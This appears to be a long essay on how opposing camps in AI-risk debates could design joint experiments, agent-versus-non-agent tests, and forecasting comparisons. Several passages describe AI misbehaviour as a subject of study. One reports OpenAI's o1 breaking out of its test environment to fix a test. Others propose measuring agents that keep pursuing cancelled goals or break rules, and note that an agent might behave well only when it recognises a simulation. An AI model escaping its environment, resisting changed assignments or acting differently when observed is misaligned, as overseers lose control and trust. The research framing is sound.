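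A second collaboration on consciousness, INTREPID, is testing integrated information theory and two others. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the three theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of the experiments, which tests whether differences in the brain's wiring distort a person's sense of space even where there is no neural activity, as integrated information theory predicts. The result matters less for the other two theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a theory may need extra hypotheses to make a prediction about an experiment designed for a rival, so its supporters hold that prediction with little confidence. Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, a scoring rule can take that low confidence into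 account.

The scores depend on how each theory is modeled, so a theorist who dislikes the total can say that the model misrepresented the theory. Each side should therefore approve the model of its own theory, including the probabilities assigned to its assumptions, before anyone collects data.

### An experiment for Yudkowsky and LeCun

In an online discussion about whether new evidence of danger changes anyone's mind, one commenter proposed a joint experiment on AI. Two experts, such as Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who dismisses the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, would find an experiment whose result they predict differently. People from both camps would run it. The two experts would bet publicly on the result, and each would promise in advance to concede if they lost. The commenter cited Tetlock's finding that experts remember giving higher probabilities to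 what happened than they did, and worried that without advance predictions, every result gives both sides another chance to say they were right.

The promise to concede is a good idea because conceding a bet is much easier than conceding a theory, so people will actually do it. The science magazine Nautilus describes a precedent. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, after the first results of the consciousness experiment, but he did not give up integrated information theory, which he supports.

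Going by the record so far, Yudkowsky and LeCun would probably both keep their general views, and each would think the result slightly favoured him. Most of the benefit would go to researchers who had not yet taken a side, because they would see what each man had predicted. The two men might also discover, as Latham and Erez did, that they had been talking about different conditions.

Either side might refuse to take part. In a similar discussion, one reader doubted that many sceptics care enough about the subject to put in the work, and another pointed out that no single sceptic speaks for the rest. Tetlock has long promoted joint experiments, but he is less confident about them in disputes with high policy stakes, where opponents have political allies to satisfy and may demand stronger proof from the other side than from their own. Less famous researchers from each camp would be freer to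 risk losing. The experiment should also be short. In the consciousness experiment, more than two years passed between the publication of the protocol and the results, and the results of an AI experiment that slow would be about models that hardly anyone still used. An experiment that took weeks would leave time for the second round, in which each side tests its excuses.

The biggest obstacle is the assumption that today's systems resemble the ones Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about. Suppose the experiment tests whether a safety rule that a model follows in training will break down in unfamiliar situations. If the resemblance holds, the probability of a breakdown is 90% under Yudkowsky's theory and 10% under LeCun's; otherwise, it is 50% under both. If they agree that the resemblance is only 30% likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If the rule held, someone 90% sure of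 Yudkowsky's theory would fall only to 85%. If it broke down, LeCun could give up just as little confidence by saying that he would have designed the system differently. They should calculate this shift before they announce the bet, because an audience expecting a decisive test would otherwise learn only afterwards that losing would lower a confident supporter's estimate by about five percentage points.

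## Designing a test of agents against non-agents in new, complex environments

The experiment for Yudkowsky and LeCun would be weak if today's systems differ too much from the ones they argue about. An earlier step in the argument may be easier to test. Yudkowsky and several others expect AI systems that choose their own actions to outperform systems that only answer questions. Companies already build both kinds, so researchers could give them the same unfamiliar, complicated tasks and compare their performance.

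Both sides expect agents to beat non-agents at many tasks, so finding out which kind does better would settle little. The proposal needs a more precise prediction and a way to give the non-agents a fair chance.

### What each side expects

An *agent* here means a system that chooses a sequence of actions toward a goal and adjusts it based on what it observes. A *non-agent system* answers questions or performs bounded tasks while a person or a fixed program decides the next step. Google Maps is a non-agent system because it suggests a route that a person then drives.

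Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will replace tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. A system that waits for a person's approval can go only as fast as the person. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. The overseer can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. The people contributed a good deal at first, but Gwern writes that from around 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

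Gwern also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people feed it. For example, a trial that can stop once its results are clear often needs only a fraction of the observations of a fixed-size trial. Chai and Railton (2025) make a similar argument in *Agency in Humans and AI*, citing the game-playing system AlphaZero, which improved as its developers removed human input. But AlphaZero could practise by playing against itself, and a system in a truly new environment gets no such practice.

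Yudkowsky's theory that solving new problems requires choosing actions for their outcomes leads to the same expectation, although Ngo doubted that the theory was precise enough to predict anything about AI. Nate Soares (2023) applied the idea to long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A large engineering project keeps running into surprises, so a system that completes one must be good at finding out what has gone wrong and correcting it. Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it.

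People who reject this claim hold different views. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which people get very broad abilities from a large collection of AI services. Each service does a bounded task, and nobody needs a single agent with long-term goals. Drexler does not think agents are harmless or impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

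In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain observations and estimate how likely its explanations are, without pursuing goals. They argue that it could form hypotheses and design good experiments, so science would not need agents trained by trial and error. They also want to use it to check agents' proposed actions. In February 2025, it was still a research plan.

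One person who replied to Gwern's essay accepts that people will build useful agents, but expects most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict fixed data. They expect the part that makes a system an agent to add comparatively little.

### Why a lead would not be enough

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always at least match a tool. The agent can act when acting helps and otherwise only answer, as a tool does. Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency. Both sides might therefore give a 95% chance to "agents will score higher overall", which would make that prediction useless as a test.

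They are more likely to disagree about how the lead changes with the task. In a familiar task, somebody can write out the steps beforehand, or the model can recall them from its training data, so a non-agent loses little by leaving the decisions to others. In an unfamiliar task, nobody knows the right steps until somebody has tried something and seen what happens. If Gwern and Soares are right, the agents' lead should grow as tasks become less familiar. If question-answering systems can keep pace, the lead should stay about the same, because the agents' other advantages, such as convenience, help equally in both kinds of task. The quantity to measure is:

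growth = (agents' success − non-agents' success, on unfamiliar tasks) − (agents' success − non-agents' success, on familiar tasks)

The subtraction cancels any advantage that raises the agents' success by the same amount everywhere, such as a better connection to the software they use.

Gwern's proof does not guarantee that the agent's lead will grow, because it requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. An agent is most likely to lack that data in an unfamiliar environment. It may waste actions or commit to a wrong theory of how the environment works, and its lead would then shrink.

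The two sides also have to agree on a scale for measuring the agents' lead. Suppose agents succeed at 98% of familiar tasks and non-agents at 90%, but on unfamiliar tasks agents succeed at 50% and non-agents at 30%. The lead grows from 8 percentage points to 20, but it shrinks when measured in odds, because the agents' odds of success fall from 5.4 times the non-agents' to 2.3 times. Both scales are defensible, so whichever side dislikes the result will prefer the other scale. A reasonable rule is to answer no if the lead grows by less than 10 points. If it grows by at least 10 points, the answer is yes if the lead also grows in odds and "unclear" if it doesn't, as in this example.

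### When one model can be both

The leading agents and the leading question-answering systems often run on the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes them by the "agentic loop", in which software around the model lets it act, see the result and act again. A single prompt or a preset workflow has no such loop. Researchers could therefore run one model with and without the loop.

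Telling when the loop is really absent is harder. Gwern quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, who thought advanced AI could work much like Google Maps. Under this definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some aim, given the existing data, but the tool displays its answer while the agent carries it out. This works for Google Maps because the existing data include the roads. In an unfamiliar environment, the existing data do not contain the answer, so somebody has to gather more data, query the tool again and repeat. If a program does this automatically, the tool has become part of an agent.

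Bengio's team recognises that a non-agent can be turned into an agent. According to an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a bad actor could do this to the Scientist AI by asking it how to achieve a goal and continually feeding it the results of each action. A commenter on the summary thought the distinction between agents and non-agents was too sharp. He argued that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves".

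An earlier attempt at a bet failed for this reason. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked as often as a random novel from an American bookstore. He gave an 85% chance that, if this happened, a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, but said he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that the definition was almost the whole disagreement, and that science could not yet provide one. The first commenter suggested asking a panel of AI researchers how strongly a system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unresolved if the answer was unclear.

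The two sides can avoid much of this by agreeing on which decisions to take away from the model, without agreeing on what agency is. Chai and Railton provide a useful checklist of seven capacities that agents have to different degrees: representing their surroundings, having goals, expecting results, choosing actions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A non-agent setup can keep the model's ability to represent and predict while a person or a program does the choosing and planning. Four setups of the same model would cover most of the objections.

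| Setup | Who decides the next step | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model | The performance to beat |
| Non-agent with a fixed program | A program that its authors finished before they saw the tasks | The main comparison |
| Non-agent with a person | A person without special knowledge, who can ask the model questions | A check on whether human judgement can replace the model's |
| Non-agent with the agent's notes | Nobody; the model reads everything the agent observed while exploring and then gives one complete plan | A check on whether the agent's advantage came from exploring well |

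The fixed program might try every available action a few times, prompt the model for an explanation of what happened and a complete plan, and then carry out the plan. It could not ask the model what to try next. The opponents should write this program, because otherwise they could blame a defeat on its design. The proponents should be able to veto any feature that would turn it into an agent.

If all four setups use the same model, both sides could object to how it was trained. Developers train many current models to complete tasks by trial and error, so Gwern could say that the non-agents owe some of their intelligence to practice as agents. Bengio could say that a real Scientist AI would do better than a chatbot acting as one. Training two models from scratch with equal computing power, one on prediction alone and one on tasks as well, would address both objections but cost far more. The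 single-model test should therefore come first, with a written assumption that a current model that only answers questions performs about as well as a purpose-built non-agent would.

### Equal compute, information and human help

An agent that works for hours uses much more computing power than a model that answers once. Each setup should therefore have the same computing budget, which the non-agents can use to draft and compare many plans. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows one way to record resource use. It compares two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, and reports the time and peak memory each used alongside the tasks it completed. Both are agents, so the result doesn't help settle this dispute.

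Because people are slow, a strict time limit would mostly test Gwern's economic argument, which few dispute. For the main result, everyone should have plenty of time, and the researchers can report separately how the ranking changes under a deadline.

Equal information should mean equal access to each environment, for example 200 actions. The agent may learn more from its 200 actions because it chose them well, and the experiment should keep that advantage because it is part of what Gwern claims. The fourth setup measures how much the choice of actions matters by giving the model the agent's notes. If the model then does as well as the agent did, the agent's lead came from choosing what to look at. If the model still does much worse, the agent must have gained something by correcting itself along the way.

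A person who decides the next step might also solve the task without the model. To measure this, the researchers need a group of people who work alone. If people succeed at 55% of the tasks by themselves and 60% with the model, the model has contributed very little.

It would also be worth letting the fixed program revise its plan a small number of times, such as one or five. Gwern mentions a result from queueing theory that choosing the better of two queues greatly reduces the longest delays, while choosing among more than two adds little. If a single revision likewise closed most of the gap between the fixed program and the agent, agents would still lead in unfamiliar environments, but bounded systems with a little feedback would do almost as well. Drexler's side could reasonably count that in its favour, so both sides should agree beforehand how many revisions the main comparison allows.

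### Grading how unfamiliar and how long a task is

Length is easier to measure than unfamiliarity, because researchers can time how long skilled people take, as METR does. The test should include long tasks with few surprises and short tasks with many, because length and unfamiliarity may have different effects. One commenter on Soares's post found his argument plausible for tasks with continual surprises, but was not sure that it applied to design work, which can take just as long.

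Unfamiliar tasks are usually also harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. One solution is to use two versions of each new environment that differ only in whether the player receives a written rulebook. Both versions are equally complicated, but without the rulebook the player has to discover the rules. A well-known game of similar length can serve as a third, fully familiar condition. A separate copy of the model must play each version, so that no copy plays without the rulebook after having read it.

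The researchers can then check whether the tasks are unfamiliar to the model by asking it, before it plays, to predict the results of twenty actions. If it predicts most of them correctly without the rulebook, the environment resembles something in its training data, and the researchers should move that environment to a more familiar level.

Software can generate new environments in large numbers. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which consists of familiar programming problems, so a test of adaptability may mostly measure general ability. Using the same model in every setup guards against this by keeping general ability constant.

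Measuring how much the agents' lead grows from one task type to the other takes more runs than measuring their overall lead. If success rates are near 50% and each combination of setup and task type gets n independent runs, the standard error of the growth is about 1/√n. Keeping that error to 5 percentage points takes 400 runs for each of the four combinations, or 1,600 in all. Measuring the overall lead with the same precision would take 400 in all.

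*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It compared different ways of giving an agent access to its memories, and released the records of 298 completed runs. The paper describes its comparison as "directional rather than statistically decisive", since a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 37% of the time if memory had no effect. A test that divided 298 runs among the four combinations would estimate the growth with a standard error of nearly 12 points, larger than the 10-point threshold.

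### ARC-AGI-3 and the surrounding software

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, already provides suitable environments. It is a collection of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at release, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

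On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with two different *harnesses* (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and manages what it can see of earlier play. The lower score came from a standard harness used for every company's models. The higher score came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view when it makes a decision. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

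If a researcher ran an agent with OpenAI's features and a non-agent with the standard harness, the agent could lead by 37 points even if choosing its own actions had contributed nothing. The subtraction in the growth formula might not remove this error. Good memory management probably helps more in a long game with no rulebook, because the player has more discoveries to remember, so the harness alone could make the lead grow.

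The point about ARC-AGI-3 also applies to SWE-agent, a system for software engineering. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), SWE-agent's performance depends on the actions available to it, the form of its feedback and the environment in which it runs, as well as on the model.

The natural remedy is to give every setup the same harness, but that requires deciding what counts as agency. Gwern includes the use of long-term memory among the choices that make agents more intelligent. If the model decides what to remember, he could reasonably object to a harness that takes this decision away. But a fixed rule written by engineers isn't part of agency, so the non-agents should have it too. The main comparison could give every setup the same fixed memory rule, and a further run could let the agent manage its own memory. The difference between the agent's two scores would show how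 much managing its own memory helps.

The original games all lack instructions, so the researchers would have to write rulebooks to create the more familiar version. They would also need new games, because Astra with OpenAI's features already scores too high on the current ones for a lead to grow. In March, almost every model would have failed them in every setup. A set of games may separate agents from non-agents for only a few months between being too hard and too easy, so the two sides should test the difficulty just before the main experiment. Even a new game may be fairly familiar to a model trained on many similar ones, and the prediction quiz should reveal that.

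### What the test is worth, and whether it is too late

The two sides have not published probabilities for this result, so the numbers in the next table are invented. The proponents give an 85% chance that the agents' lead grows as the environments become less familiar, and the opponents give 40%, 60% or 80%.

| Opponents' probability of a growing lead | Bits for the proponents if it grows | Bits for the opponents if it does not | Expected bits if the proponents are right | Expected bits if the opponents are right |
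|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

If the opponents say 40%, this is a good test by the standards of AI disputes, worth about half as much as an 80/20 question. A negative result would be more informative than a positive one, because it would multiply a bystander's odds on the opponents' view by four. If the opponents have moved to 80%, the test is worth about a fiftieth of what it would be at 40%, and 1,600 long runs would be a waste of money.

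The success of agents by late 2026 may already have moved them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that agents have improved rapidly since late 2024, particularly in software engineering. Chai and Railton cite a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents. These facts support Gwern's economic argument fairly well, because companies are choosing agents over simpler tools.

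These results are weaker evidence that agents' lead over non-agents grows with unfamiliarity. Language models are trained on so much code that software engineering is among their most familiar subjects, so success there is little evidence about new environments. The ARC-AGI-3 games are new environments, but the scores come from models acting as agents. Without scores for non-agents on the same games, nobody can calculate the agents' lead or whether it grows. An opponent who said 40% in 2025 could therefore still say 40% without ignoring any evidence. Someone who mainly doubted that AI could cope with unfamiliar games at all should have changed their forecast a good deal.

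Before anyone writes a rulebook, Gwern, Drexler, Bengio and a few people who share their views could each give a probability that agents will have a growing lead over non-agents. Asking them would cost almost nothing. Their answers may not divide into two camps. Bengio's position is mainly about science, so he might expect agents to pull ahead in games but not in designing experiments, and a version of the test with simulated laboratories would then be more useful to him. If everybody's answer is above 75%, they agree about this step and can spend the money on studying what goals such agents acquire.

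### From better performance to dangerous goals

Even a large and growing lead would not show that agents acquire dangerous goals. Suppose a bystander thinks there is a 50% chance that unfamiliar tasks require agents, and a 20% chance that, if they do, the resulting systems will develop dangerous goals. If she sees no danger otherwise, she puts the overall chance of dangerous goals at 10%. If the opponents had given a positive result a 40% chance, that result would raise her 50% to 68%, but her overall estimate only to about 14%. Most of her remaining doubt is about the link between performance and goals, which this test does not measure.

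In an online argument about whether predictions of AI catastrophe are falsifiable, one participant said that the worried side had made a testable prediction that set it apart from people who expected AI to remain tool-like. He granted that this prediction could not separate the worried side from critics who also expected agents but thought they would be harmless.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example is suggestive, but o1 was still pursuing the goal that people had given it. Critics of Soares's post compare such a system to an employee who works hard at whatever the manager assigns and drops it when told to. A defender of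 the post answered that this would still count as wanting, and that whether people can control the wants is a separate question. That seems right, and a second test should address the question of control directly.

The second test needs agents that differ in skill and training. In the discussion of Bengio's proposal, one defender suggested that danger depends on how a system is trained. The danger would be greatest if the system were rewarded for distant outcomes, such as a company's share price after years of rapid decisions, and least if each output were scored by itself, whatever its consequences. Researchers could train several small models in each of these ways and save copies of each model as it gets better at long, unfamiliar tasks.

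Each copy would then work in a simulated office with a clear assignment and rule, such as not using the finance department's account. Partway through, the researchers would cancel the assignment, replace it with a conflicting one, or make it much easier to finish if the copy broke the rule. They would record how often each copy continued with the old goal or broke the rule.

Both sides may expect agents trained on distant outcomes to misbehave more often, so confirming this would not show which side is right. A more useful test would measure whether misbehaviour becomes more common as skill increases while the kind of training stays the same. It should if skill itself brings stubborn goals, as Soares's argument implies, but it need not if developers can train a skilled agent to pursue only what its user currently wants.

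An agent's skill also affects the measurement. A weak agent may break the rule because it forgot it, or obey it because it never found the shortcut, so the researchers should count only runs in which the agent could state the rule and had found the shortcut. A very skilled agent might behave well because it recognised the office as a simulation, and the proponents could fairly offer that explanation if they had listed it in advance. The researchers can test it by showing the same model records from simulated and real offices and seeing whether it can tell them apart. If it can't, the proponents should accept good behaviour as evidence against their view. The opponents should say before the first run how large an increase in rule-breaking would make them raise their forecast of dangerous goals, and how much they would raise it.

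## Adding up many weak tests when no single one decides

The comparison of agents with non-agents would take 1,600 runs, and the olympiad bet took three and a half years to produce one bit of evidence. Two sides that cannot find or carry out a strong test can instead forecast the answers to many small questions and add up the results. This works only if the questions differ enough from one another and neither side can fill the list with questions that favour it.

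### How many questions it takes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the results on independent questions, or adding their bits, gives the total evidence for one view over the other. Ten-to-one evidence is log2(10), or 3.3 bits. The olympiad bet, with 16% on one side and 8% on the other, gave about 0.05 expected bits, so two people would need about 67 questions like it to expect ten-to-one evidence. They would need only three questions with 80% on one side and 20% on the other, at 1.2 expected bits each.

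Those figures are averages, and the actual total depends a good deal on luck. Suppose the view that gives 80% is right. Each yes adds two bits and each no subtracts two. With three questions, the total passes 3.3 bits (ten to one) only if all three answers are yes, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The chance rises to 82% with four questions and 90% with six. If Yudkowsky's 16% were right for each of the 67 weaker questions, the total would have about an even chance of reaching ten to one, and about one chance in seven of favouring the wrong view.

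### Questions that share a cause

Questions about AI are rarely independent, because a better way to train language models raises scores on many benchmarks at once. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. When the first forecasts came due, AI had done far better on both than forecasters expected. If one improvement caused both surprises, counting them as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

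A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. Write n for the number of questions and ρ for the average correlation between their results, supposing that one of the views is right. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same way. Then:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Questions asked | Worth at a correlation of 0.05 | Worth at 0.2 | Worth at 0.5 |
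|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 67 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, no number of questions can provide more evidence than five independent ones. The 67 questions like the olympiad bet would then provide about 0.24 bits, or odds of only 1.2 to 1, and adding another thousand would hardly help. To reach ten to one at that correlation, each question has to provide at least 0.66 bits by itself. The formula is exact only for certain bell-shaped measurements, but the ceiling is a good reason to look for a few strong questions before collecting a hundred weak ones.

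The two sides can avoid guessing the correlation if they forecast each question again after the earlier ones resolve. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of passing each of two exams under view A, and a 10% chance under view B. If AI passes both, multiplying the original ratios gives 3 × 3, or 9. But under either view, passing the first exam makes passing the second more likely, so the chance for the second rises to 80% under A and 60% under B. The correct ratio is 30/10 × 80/60, or 4.

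Whoever makes these later forecasts must still assume that the view is right. A sceptic who half changes his mind after the first exam will himself expect AI to pass the second. If he enters that forecast for his old view, the view will get credit for something he learnt from its failure.

### Clusters that bear on a large question

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, has proposed answering large questions with *Bayesian question clusters*, sets of small yes/no questions whose answers together help answer the large one. In *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*, Muehlhauser asked for questions of this kind about AI.

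For the forecast that AI systems will do nearly all AI research by 2032, a cluster might include the questions of whether a leading AI company will halve its human research staff by 2029 and whether most papers at a major conference that year will credit AI with the main idea. Suppose that, on the proponent's view, the staff cuts have a 30% chance and, if they happen, the papers have a 40% chance of crediting AI. On the opponent's view, the chances are 5% and 10%. If the company cuts its staff but the papers credit people, the ratio is 30/5 × 60/90, or 4 in the proponent's favour. The result on the papers counts against her, but it only lowers the ratio from 6 to 4.

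A cluster can also measure the wrong thing. Twenty questions about benchmark scores might settle how fast AI is improving but provide little evidence about whether it will be dangerous. Each question therefore needs a probability under each answer to the large question, even if its subject seems obviously relevant. The conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues are a more elaborate kind of cluster that can represent the links between small questions as well as the link from each one to extinction.

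### Why a single record can mislead

People often want to know whom to trust, which requires comparing forecasters instead of views. Checking that a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that the events to which she gives 40% happen about 40% of the time, isn't enough to show that she knows the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that somebody who knows nothing about it can be calibrated by choosing her forecasts partly at random, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) recount in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*.

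In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that other tests have the same weakness. His result covers any test that a true expert, someone who knows the real probabilities, passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Suppose an adversary picks the events to make an ignorant forecaster fail. The argument has three steps.

1. If the forecaster knew how the adversary was randomising, she could announce those probabilities. She would then be a true expert and pass at least 95% of the time.
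2. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, covers contests like this one. If a player can do that well against every randomising plan that she knows about, she has a randomising plan of her own that does as well without knowing the adversary's.
3. She can therefore pass at least 95% of the time whatever happens, knowing only how the test works.

This version covers a fixed number of forecasts. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) credit Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, with extending the result to all tests that judge a single forecaster's predictions as events unfold.

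The theorem proves that a cheating strategy exists, but not that it is easy to calculate, and researchers have found several ways around the theorem. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, restrict the theories a forecaster may hold and require her to name a date by which she will have learnt enough to make a sharp prediction. An ignorant forecaster cannot pass this test by cheating. One could ask for a similar date from anyone who says it is too early to test their view of AI.

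*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) lets the tester use her own prior beliefs about what will happen. She can then usually tell experts from pretenders, but she will reject some real experts when she would have learnt the true probabilities quickly without them. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract that pays according to the outcome, and examines whether the forecaster would accept it.

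### Why comparing two forecasters is easier

The difficulty disappears if a second forecaster knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a likelihood-ratio test can then identify the informed forecaster within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are close to hers.

Suppose an adversary secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the daily chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. A forecaster who knows only this can say 50% on the first day, and judged alone, she cannot be faulted. A rival who saw the coin will say 90% or 10% and will usually score better. After a few days, the first forecaster will have worked out from the weather how the coin landed, and their forecasts will be nearly the same. Because she gave half her weight to the right answer at the start, her total score can never be more than one bit worse than her rival's.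 The test may not identify the informed forecaster, but by then it hardly matters which one people use.

Feinberg and Stewart use a different test, called *cross-calibration*. It groups all the occasions on which, for example, one forecaster put the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and the other put it at 30%, then checks how often unemployment rose. It cannot have risen on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if the forecasters disagree in this way often enough, at least one of them must fail. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. A false expert tested alongside a true one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. If no true expert is present, a stricter version can still stop two false experts from both passing, but it also fails some true experts.

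"Often enough" is a hard condition to meet in AI disputes. When one side gives an event a 40% chance and the other gives it 30%, the outcome provides an expected 0.033 bits of evidence if the 40% figure is right. The two sides would need about a hundred independent questions like this to expect ten-to-one evidence.

The likelihood ratio also gives some protection against being misled by luck. If one forecaster has the right probabilities, her rival has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting ahead of her by 20 to 1. He gets that far ahead only on sequences of events to which he gave at least 20 times the probability she did. His probabilities for those sequences cannot add up to more than 1, so hers, which are the correct ones, cannot add up to more than 1/20. This holds even if the two sides check the score after every question, provided that each forecasts the next question in light of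 the earlier results.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved that essentially only one test meets three requirements for a fair comparison of two forecasters. The test must ignore who the forecasters are. It must give neither forecaster reason to expect that it will strongly favour her rival. If events occur that one forecaster thought much more likely than her rival did, it must be possible for her to come out ahead. The test that meets these requirements gives each forecaster a share of the score proportional to the probability she assigned to the whole sequence of events that occurred. A bystander who initially thought both forecasters equally likely to be right would divide her belief between them in the same way.

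A forecaster can win this test and still be wrong. In one of Kavaler and Smorodinsky's examples, the chance of rain is always 50%, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. On average, the first gains 0.7 bits a day on the second, so after ten days she would typically be ahead by more than 100 to 1. Neither side of an AI dispute is likely to know the true probabilities, so this example is a better guide to what a comparison can achieve than those in which one forecaster does.

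### What the tournament found

One real case for comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to get superforecasters and specialists to persuade each other. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. The institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

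Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results. The last two columns below are calculated from those probabilities.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio | Bits for the experts |
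|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

If the four results were independent, the experts would lead by 6 bits, or about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent questions, and the lead shrinks to about 2.4 bits, or 5 to 1. Without forecasts of the later results conditional on the earlier ones, the correct figure is a matter of judgement. The institute also singled out these results because they were surprising, so even the smaller lead may overstate the experts' advantage.

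The superforecasters did better on the climate technology questions, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI.

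Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. This is a practical counterpart to Sandroni's theorem, since rules that contain no knowledge of AI or nuclear weapons did at least as well as people who knew a good deal about them.

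### Does a good short-run record carry over?

The argument for trusting a good short-term record on long-term questions is that people forecast both with the same habits and often the same picture of the world. Someone who keeps underestimating AI probably has a mistaken idea of how it develops, which should also affect her forecast for 2050. A little evidence suggests that accuracy lasts beyond a few months. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) examined forecasts from a Metaculus tournament on AI and found no strong evidence that those made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

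Two years is still a long way from 2100. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. They earned their reputations on short-term ones, and Karger and colleagues note that feedback about existential risks comes slowly, so they get little chance to correct their errors.

Short records also provide very little evidence about rare events. Suppose one person gives a certain disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. If ten years pass without it, the second person gains only 0.13 bits, although she may look like the more sensible forecaster. One disaster would put the first person ahead by 3.3 bits. A rule of always predicting no change can look sensible for the same reason, but it would be a very poor guide to whether AI will transform the world.

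The institute compared each tournament participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of several long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

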